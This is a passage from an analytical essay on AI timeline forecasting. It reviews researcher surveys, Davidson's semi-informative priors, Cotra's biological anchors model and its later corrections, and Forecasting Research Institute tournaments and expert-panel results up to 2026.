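Respondents expect HLMI sooner when asked for years than when asked for probabilities, although the two questions should give the same curve. In 2023, people given fixed probabilities reached even odds of HLMI after 17 years on average, compared with 34 years for people given fixed years. In the raw answers, the median respondent asked when the chance would reach 50% said 20 years, while the median respondent asked for the chance within 20 years said 30%. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally, which makes their 2047 forecast a compromise between the two.

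The gap between tasks and occupations is larger. It was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023, although the two milestones should fall close together. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue undisrupted. The question on full automation came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made people more cautious. Some may also have thought that full automation required companies to adopt the machines, even though the instructions were to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment.

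Misreading can't fully explain the inconsistency, because the 2016 answers also conflict over a single job. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, yet they expected it to take 109 years to automate the work of an AI researcher, which HLMI would have to be able to do. It seems more likely that many respondents had no settled view and made up an answer to fit each question.

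### Scoring the narrower milestones

The HLMI forecasts cannot be scored yet, but the AI Impacts surveys also covered narrower tasks, 32 of them in 2016. In 2023, Asterisk compared the forecasts for these tasks with what AI had done by then. The 2016 respondents did well. They had been too early on six milestones and too late on six, and only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been confident that AI would have beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, but it hadn't.

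The 2022 respondents answered the same questions and did badly. Asterisk counted nine milestones that AI had reached, all of them earlier than forecast. The respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. The table shows a selection, with the forecasts as Asterisk reports them.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
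| Sort images into previously unseen classes | 2020–21 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
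| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | By 2026 |

The 2022 respondents predicted that the milestones in the first three rows were three to five years away, but AI had already reached them. For example, the poker program Pluribus had beaten a World Series champion in 2019, the year the earlier respondents had predicted. AI Impacts had kept the old questions so that the surveys would be comparable, and respondents may reasonably have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done.

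The results in Asterisk allow a good test of that explanation. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and, in the judges' view, reached five more milestones. The questions about those milestones contained no trick, and the right answer was "almost immediately", but the respondents said four, five, five, nine and ten years. So the oddity of the question cannot be the main reason for the errors.

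Asterisk suggests instead that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever year it is. If so, forecast dates should slip by about six years over six years. If people had a fixed date in mind and learned nothing new, the dates should not slip. The median slip across the milestones was three years. Asterisk's account would also explain why the 2016 respondents looked so accurate. They gave "five to ten years" for tasks of medium difficulty, and language models happened to be able to do many of them within that time.

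The grades are somewhat subjective. Asterisk's two lists differ on whether AI had reached two of the milestones, transcribing accented speech and building a 3D model from a video. Counting both as reached would mean that eleven of the 2022 respondents' forecasts were too late, instead of nine.

The largest surprises since the 2023 survey have been in mathematics. Respondents expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top journal and 27 years (until 2050) to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as *Live Science* reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. It does not quite meet the survey's standard, which requires the system to work "without more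 input from humans", because the mathematician Levent Alpöge guided Claude's approach, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Navier–Stokes result comes closer to meeting it. The journal milestone is harder to judge because it also requires the AI to think up the theorems it proves. Even with these qualifications, the forecasts were wrong by about two decades.

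Forecasts for software tasks were too late by a smaller margin. The 2023 respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model unaided. AI agents now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so they can probably do both.

Most of the errors since 2022 have been underestimates of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and found that AI experts had again expected too little, although they did better than forecasters known for their record on geopolitical events. The clearest overestimates were for games and physical work, such as Angry Birds and laundry.

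### From milestones to the headline dates

Respondents in 2023 put a Millennium problem 27 years away and HLMI 24 years away, so they evidently thought great mathematics would be one of the last things AI would manage. AI has now managed it. Either progress is faster than they expected across the board, in which case HLMI may also come decades earlier than the surveys suggest, or they were wrong about the order in which AI would gain these abilities.

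There is good evidence that respondents were wrong about the order in which AI would reach milestones. In the 2022 survey, the correlation between the expected order and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2. HLMI requires *every* task, so its date depends on the slowest one. The 2023 respondents expected AI to take 17 years to learn to wire a new house, and proofs about fluid flow provide little evidence about whether that forecast was too long. The results in mathematics and software are much stronger evidence about milestones restricted to cognitive work, such as TED-AI, but none of these surveys asked about such milestones.

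Even if the surveyed researchers had scored well on short-term questions, that would not have shown whether their dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that the two groups did about equally well on questions about 2025. People can agree on next year's test scores for AI models and still disagree by decades about when machines will do every job.

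The surveys show that researchers as a group take the possibility of HLMI within a few decades seriously, but disagree widely about the date. AI Impacts recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates, and the wording effects alone justify that. The 2047 forecast is also old. It dates from October 2023, and the forecast had moved by 13 years in little more than a year before that. The 2024 answers may show whether it kept moving, but the respondents had not yet seen AI solve a Millennium problem.

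## Forecasts from base rates and from the computing power of the brain, 2020 to 2022

Survey respondents rarely explain how they chose a date, so when a forecast fails, nobody can tell which belief to correct. In 2020 and 2021, two researchers at Open Philanthropy published models whose assumptions readers could examine one by one. Tom Davidson's model uses almost no knowledge of AI, only the number of years people have been trying to build it and a guess at how hard such projects usually are. Ajeya Cotra's model estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and when a developer could afford that much.

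### A base rate for something that has never happened

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI. Once a year this person is told only how much effort has gone into AI research and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI being built by a certain date. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, which is close to TED-AI.

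Laplace's rule of succession is the textbook tool for this kind of ignorance. It assumes that the chance of success is the same every year and that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally plausible at the start. After *n* failures, the chance of success next year is then 1/(*n* + 2). With 64 years of failure up to 2020, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

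Davidson thought this far too high. In 1956, the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten years, which nobody familiar with ambitious research projects should have believed. Because the rule starts out so optimistic, its estimate is still too high after 64 years without AGI.

So Davidson made the chance of success in the first year an input, 1/*m*. It is as if the observer had already watched *m* imaginary years, one of which brought success. After *n* real years of failure, the chance for the next year is 1/(*m* + *n*). To get the chance over *k* years, one multiplies the chances of failing in each of them:

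(*m*+*n*−1)/(*m*+*n*) × (*m*+*n*)/(*m*+*n*+1) × … × (*m*+*n*+*k*−2)/(*m*+*n*+*k*−1)

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves

P(arrival within *k* years) = 1 − (*m*+*n*−1)/(*m*+*n*+*k*−1)

Davidson chose *m* by asking how long comparable things have taken. The most relevant comparison seemed to be ambitious technologies that a scientific field is openly trying to build. He listed 11 that had succeeded, after a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he conservatively assumed a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years, which corresponds to *m* = 300. He also considered notable mathematical conjectures, which have been resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. He called all these arguments fairly weak. He favoured a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as the central estimate.

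By 2026 the effort to build AGI had lasted 70 years. With *m* = 300, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/370. Within five years it is 1 − 369/374, or 1.3%, and within ten years it is 1 − 369/379, or 2.6%. With *m* = 100, the chance of AGI within ten years is 1 − 169/179, or 5.6%.

Seventy years of failure have only lowered the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/370. Someone who expected a project to take centuries learns very little from its failure in the first few decades. A person who puts the chance of AGI within ten years at one in a thousand therefore can't base that on the failures alone. They must have thought in 1956 that AGI would take thousands of years, or know something about AI that the isolated observer does not.

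### Counting researchers or computation instead of years

A year of AI research in 2020 involved far more people and machines than a year in 1960, so Davidson tried two other ways of counting attempts.

In one version, an attempt is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. Davidson assumed that a probability of 1/300 a year was reasonable for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. The AI literature had been growing at about 11%. At that rate, a field makes as many 1% increases in one year as a typical field makes in two and a half (ln 1.11/ln 1.043 = 2.5). Each past year of failure and each future year of research therefore counts two and a half times as much, and the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%.

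In the other version, an attempt is a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run. Davidson supposed that five doublings of compute were worth about as much as one doubling of research effort. The chance of AGI by 2036 would be 7% if the largest run that year cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. (After mixing in some estimates based on biology, several of which started the count of failures much later, he settled on 15%.) He called the $100 million case conservative. It assumed that hardware would become 100 times cheaper and that the budget would be 22 times that of OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest run at the time. Training compute would then grow about 2,200-fold by 2036, but it has already grown about 10,000-fold.

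The table applies each version starting from 2026. The row for training compute is based on growth since 2020, which is assumed to continue at fivefold a year.

| Rule | AGI within 5 years | AGI within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Years, first-year chance 1/1000 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Years, 1/300 | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Years, 1/100 | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| Researcher-years, based on 1/300 | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| Training compute, based on 1/300 | 6.7% | 12% |
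| Laplace's rule | 6.6% | 12% |

For his final estimate, Davidson put 30% of the initial weight on each of the three ways of counting and 10% on AGI being impossible. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other inputs that he found plausible gave chances from 1% to 18% by 2036.

### What the prior leaves out

The model ignores how close AI has come to AGI. It counts every year without AGI as a failure, even one in which programs learn to write software, and each failure slightly lowers the probability for the following year. Davidson listed this as a weakness and noted that some people consider evidence of such progress the most important kind. In 2021 he thought the omission made the near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. AI is far more capable in 2026, so the omission now more likely makes them too low.

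Other readers object to the idea of an attempt. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the model by Epoch AI, argued that a "first trial" is not a clear-cut event, has no sensible probability and gives no information about later trials. The formula implies some chance of AGI in 1956, when nobody was going to build it. Davidson had tested how much this matters by simulating projects that must complete ten steps in order. Their chance of success is close to zero in the early years and climbs later. If the ten-step model and the original model give the same chance of success in the first hundred years, their yearly chances agree to within a factor of about two after the first fifty. This answers the objection reasonably well, but only for someone with no idea how many of the steps remain.

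A forecaster is meant to update a prior on further evidence. The 2.6% chance for the next ten years is odds of about 1 to 37. If, purely for illustration, AI's present abilities were 20 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, the odds would become 20 to 37, or a 35% chance. Starting from 5.6%, the same evidence would give 54%. The choice of prior still matters, but the factor of 20 matters more, and Davidson's framework doesn't help to estimate that factor, which requires some idea of what it would take to build strong AI.

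### The brain as a measure of the task

Cotra took the requirement from the brain, as Moravec had done. But a fast enough computer still needs a program, and by 2020 developers were producing their programs by training. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, therefore estimated the computation needed to *train* a transformative model. ("TAI" is transformative AI, and in an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) she described this as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast.)

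The calculation starts with the brain's speed, which Cotra's colleague Joseph Carlsmith had put at around 10¹⁵ operations a second, ten times Moravec's 1998 figure. Cotra assumed that a machine would need ten times as many, 10¹⁶, because the designs of 2020 seemed somewhat cruder than the brain. She counted operations per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. A model that reads text processes three or four words in that time.

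Cotra then estimated the size of the network in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input, and she assumed that a transformative model would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. This gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

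Larger networks need more training data. Experiments with language models suggested that the number of data points should rise with roughly the 0.8th power of the number of parameters, which gave a median of about 22 trillion. The last ingredient is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. When a model predicts the next word, it finds out almost at once. When it runs a research project, it may not find out for months. The formula is

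training compute = operations per subjective second × subjective seconds per horizon × number of data points

With a horizon of 32 seconds, this comes to 10¹⁶ × 32 × 2.2 × 10¹³, or about 10³¹ operations. GPT-3 had taken 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so the requirement was about 30 million times larger.

Cotra said the horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty and could plausibly be anything from one second to several years. She expected models trained on short horizons to do plenty of useful work, such as answering customers' calls or completing code. But some human abilities, especially learning new skills efficiently, came from natural selection, where feedback comes once a generation. If a transformative model needs such abilities, it may have to be trained on horizons of years. Cotra split the range into three anchors and added three more based on other biological quantities.

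| Anchor | What training is assumed to require | Median operations (2020 methods) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
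| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 20% |
| Evolution | Everything nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the anchors suggest | – | 10% |

Each anchor is a broad distribution around its median. The evolution figure assumes that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the nervous system of a nematode worm. For the lifetime figure, a brain running at 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds performs 10²⁴ operations, about three times as many as it took to train GPT-3. Cotra set the median 10,000 times higher. Epoch AI explain in a guide to her report that she did this because human designs are usually much less efficient than nature's, and because AI would probably have been transformative already if the lower figure were right.

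### From operations to a date

The medians are estimates of the computation that training would require with 2020 methods. To turn them into dates, Cotra projected three trends. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. The budget for the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years up to 1% of the richest country's GDP.

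Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, so the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10³⁴ operations would have cost $3 × 10¹⁷, thousands of times the world's annual output. On her trends, hardware becomes 1,350 times cheaper by 2046 and better algorithms reduce the requirement a thousandfold, the most she allowed for this anchor, so the cost falls to about $220 billion. One per cent of American GDP was $233 billion in 2021, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, so the run becomes affordable around then. The three cheaper anchors and half of the medium-horizon one account for 45% of the weight, so the median of the whole forecast falls a few years later.

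The full calculation gave a probability of about 8% that somebody could afford the training run by 2030, 15% by 2036, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. She thought the near-term probabilities were probably too high, because unforeseen obstacles could get in the way, and the long-term ones were too low, because researchers would have found other routes to strong AI by then. Even so, the probabilities roughly matched her overall view at the time.

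### A forecast or a bound?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the whole approach in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. Scott Alexander retold the dispute in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Yudkowsky did not believe that knowing the amount of computation in a brain, or in evolution, helps much in predicting how much a machine will need, because the machine will use it differently. He also expected new ideas that nobody could model as a steady gain in efficiency. An engineer in 1900 could not have built a working aeroplane by spending more on existing methods, but by 1920 it was no longer difficult. If current methods would not produce strong AI until the 2050s, he argued, the many people looking for better ones would probably find them first. Yudkowsky gave few numbers, but he offered the economist Bryan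 Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, had called the method the best available way to get a best guess, while warning that it was complicated and had little history behind it. His *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepted most of the specific criticisms but still defended the method. He argued that training one gigantic model with the techniques of 2020 is an unusually crude way to build transformative AI, so if developers will be able to afford even that by a certain date, they may well succeed earlier by cleverer means. The method therefore gives a rough latest date. It is also a reason to take arrival this century seriously, because by 2100 developers should be able to afford some of the more extreme amounts of computing power in Cotra's table.

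This is a good defence of the method, and it concedes much of what Yudkowsky wanted. Someone who expects a better technique by 2035 can agree that brute force would work by 2050. But a latest date for strong AI is no evidence that it is unlikely to arrive before 2030. Readers who came away with "8% by 2030, median 2050" were using the model to pinpoint the arrival date, as Cotra did when she treated its output as close to her own probabilities.

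### Cotra's revision in 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of its arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She calculated that the odds had risen from 0.15/0.85 to 0.35/0.65, so what she had seen and thought since 2020 had to be about three times as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2036 as if it wasn't.

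Her main reason was that she now thought a less capable model would be enough. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, scientific research in particular. She now thought a model that could automate most of the work in AI research would suffice, because AI could then help to develop the remaining capabilities. Such a model might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and the need for that ability had been her main reason for expecting long training horizons. She therefore gave substantial weight to a new anchor, a language model of roughly brain size with a training horizon of about one second.

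Cotra also expected investment in chips and research to rise faster than the old trends implied if AI products made money. She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, the product of three corrections of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5. At her assumed rate of improvement, correcting this alone made every date about eight years earlier for a given budget. Progress on some benchmarks had also been notably faster than forecasters predicted.

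But Cotra was also somewhat surprised that companies had not done more to turn language models into products, and she took this as a small reason to expect a later date. ChatGPT came out about four months afterwards.

She also thought that she might be changing her mind too slowly, since a large revision would make her earlier report look worse. Her list of changes gives some support to this, because it did not include faster progress in algorithms beyond what extra investment might bring. In the comments, a reader asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, when others were reporting that more recent data suggested a doubling every year.

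### Which inputs were wrong

By 2026 there were enough measurements to check the inputs one by one. Alexander did so in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using a comparison John Crox had made with Epoch AI's data. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold implied by Cotra's assumptions and similar ones in Davidson's 2023 model.

Algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall, measured in logarithms. Cotra had assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by 200%, or threefold. Physical training compute grew 3.6-fold a year, against the roughly 2.8-fold she had assumed. Alexander judges that she was close on budgets and chip prices, which meant foreseeing the boom in data centres. She had not accounted for developers training for longer. Epoch AI's more recent best guess for algorithmic progress is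 tenfold a year, which would make the error larger.

Cotra had taken the rate mainly from a single study of image classifiers. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match one early classifier, AlexNet, halved every 16 months, falling by a factor of 44 overall. That is an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers could improve faster on a narrow, well-defined benchmark than on a task as broad as transformative AI. The adjustment was reasonable but went in the wrong direction. Alexander explains that AlexNet's task was already easy and most of the simple gains had been made, whereas work at the frontier had far more room for improvement. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

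A simple calculation reproduces the effect on the dates. Training GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ operations, and the table shows when effective compute would reach each anchor if it grew from that level at a constant rate.

| Anchor | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2027 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2046 | 2034 |
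| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra's own dates are later than those in the middle column because she expected growth to slow after 2025 and put limits on it. Davidson's 2023 model, which adds the effect of AI on AI research, predicted AGI in 2043 with its original inputs and in 2030 when Crox used the measured rates instead.

The argument about the anchors mattered less than people expected. In the table, the long-horizon anchor requires ten million times as much compute as the short-horizon one, yet at the measured rate of growth developers would reach it only seven years later. Alexander similarly notes that keeping only the most plausible anchor would barely change the result. He also rules out the shortest horizons, because AI already does most tasks that take people seconds and is not yet AGI. That seems premature, because Cotra's horizon describes the feedback a model gets during training,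 which need not match the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. By the arithmetic above, a brain-sized model trained on short horizons is also still about a year away.

Several critics had noticed that Cotra's assumptions about algorithmic progress were weak. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model could depend on one or two guesses. He mainly meant the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, but he briefly mentioned the thin evidence on algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values for poorly known rates. This helps to explain why Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. She had spread her uncertainty over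 13 orders of magnitude of required compute but allowed for very little uncertainty in the growth rate, which affects the date more.

Alexander finds that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky predicted has appeared, and that progress has been about as smooth and measurable as Cotra hoped. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, but mainly because existing methods succeeded sooner than the model implied.

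The corrected date of 2030 has not yet been tested. It agrees with what many forecasters now believe, but they have seen the same data. It also assumes that growth continues for several more years, which will take a great deal of money. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year. At that pace, the company's total spending on computing would pass Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP around the end of 2027, though the cost of a single training run would take longer to reach it.

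If budgets stopped growing in 2028 while chips and algorithms kept improving at their recent rates, effective compute would grow about fourfold a year and reach the medium-horizon anchor around 2033 instead of 2031. The delay would probably be longer, because some algorithmic gains depend on scale, and algorithms might not keep improving threefold a year without growing budgets.

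## Forecasting tournaments, prediction platforms and expert panels, 2022 to 2026

Davidson and Cotra had to judge several of their inputs themselves, and nobody knew how accurate they were at that kind of judgement. Such accuracy can be measured, at least on questions that resolve within a few years. From 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put questions about AI to people whose accuracy was already on record.

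*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) traces the idea of forecasting tournaments to the 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed how fundamentally respected analysts disagreed about the cold war. He began collecting and scoring experts' predictions, and most experts did poorly. In later tournaments, funded by an American intelligence research agency, a small group of volunteers did well year after year, often on subjects they had known little about. Tetlock called them superforecasters.

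Sarma and colleagues note that pooled forecasts from skilled generalists can match or beat those of experts when the question is well specified. But superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions, mostly about politics, where forecasts of little change are usually right. The habit of expecting little change could lead to serious errors in forecasting a fast-moving technology.

### Combining forecasts

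The geometric mean of odds is another way, besides the mean and the median, to combine a group's forecasts into one number. It converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of forecasts, and converts the result back to a probability. For forecasts of 5%, 10% and 90%, the odds are 1/19, 1/9 and 9. Their product is 1/19, its cube root is 0.375, and the combined probability is 0.375/1.375, or 27%.

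| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 5%, 10% and 90% | 35% | 10% | 27% |
| The same, but 0.1% in place of 5% | 33% | 10% | 9% |
| The original three, after evidence that triples everyone's odds | 45% | 25% | 53% |

One person's switch from 5% to 0.1% hardly moves the mean and doesn't change the median, but it cuts the geometric mean of odds by two thirds. A single forecast of zero would reduce it to zero. The method therefore suits groups whose members give extreme numbers only when they believe them. The last row shows its advantage over the mean. If everybody's odds triple, the group's odds should triple too. They do under the median and the geometric mean of odds, but they rise by only about half under the mean.

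The Forecasting Research Institute mostly reports medians. Metaculus, the largest forecasting platform to cover AI, uses a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. A single extreme forecast has little effect on a median, but a median also doesn't reflect how strongly dissenters disagree, even if they turn out to be right.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants forecast alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded accurate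 forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

Superforecasters and domain experts still disagreed about AI after four months of argument. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, an indirect test that avoids having to define AGI. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%.

By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the groups did. Four of the results concerned AI. Three were scores on the tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

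| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. The questions are far from independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Multiplying the ratios between the columns would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that calculation is valid only for independent questions.

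Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts did worse on green technology, where everyone was too optimistic and they were the most optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. The experts therefore expected faster technical change than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, but were closer to the truth only on AI. Their better record on AI may come partly from knowing the subject and partly from a general optimism about technology that happened to be right for AI.

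The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants. Individuals did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median may have beaten the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favours such formulas, but the result is still a reason to take trend extrapolation seriously as an alternative to expert judgement.

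The organisers had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run views to trust, but it had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of the long-term risks. The next large batch of questions, including the one about Bostrom, resolves in 2030.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Forecasts from a single tournament go out of date. In November 2025 the Institute launched a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, who answer a new set of questions roughly every month alongside superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reported the early results.

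The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025 on the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimate for the period up to 2040 was 60%. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave at most 30%. The question resolved in September 2026, when OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution met the condition.

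On this one question, a forecast of 81% earns a Brier score of 0.04, the median forecast of 60% earns 0.16, and a forecast of 30% earns 0.49. These scores favour the optimists but don't account for how early the event came. If each expert thought the chance was the same every year, 81% by 2040 implies about a 10% chance in the first year, 60% implies 6%, and 30% implies 2%. Anyone who expected AI to keep improving would have given the first year an even lower chance. So the optimists were probably surprised too, though less than the other experts.

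Todd, a panel member, had given it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027 and calls that estimate "woefully off". The median AI researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey had expected it around 2054. Forecasters continued to underestimate the pace of progress after the Navier–Stokes result. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that, a week before the Riemann hypothesis was resolved, forecasters still expected that to happen in 2035.

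One event is weak evidence, but the panel's other forecasts about AI's abilities also underestimated it. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. The panel was much more accurate about the wider economy, where most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

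Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also read test scores too literally. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%, so low scores can climb very quickly.

### What the panel expects now

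The panel last forecast the arrival of AGI in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

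These dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century, so they do not imply a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. Multiplying by the 80% probability that it will gives roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the overall probability reaches 50% only in about 2057. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person. The definition also makes the dates somewhat later, since a laboratory might have the system well before it is on sale, cheap enough, and accepted as AGI by most of the panel.

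Forecasts of what panellists will agree on can be mistaken for probabilities. In an earlier wave, experts estimated what share of the panel would describe progress by 2030 as "rapid", and the average answer was 23%. The Institute at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then changed the wording after readers objected. The two measures differ because someone certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" thinks there is no chance that a majority will.

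The superforecasters have changed their forecasts more than the experts have. In 2022 they were much more sceptical than the experts about AGI by 2030. In the 2026 wave their conditional median for AGI was 2047, three years before the experts'. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years sooner than the experts. Part of the reason may be that superforecasters routinely revise their views. The expert panel also includes economists and policy researchers, who may be more cautious than AI specialists.

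The two later waves dealt with consequences. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers dangers such as cybercrime, and the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers benefits, including a ten-year rise in life expectancy if progress is rapid.

### Metaculus

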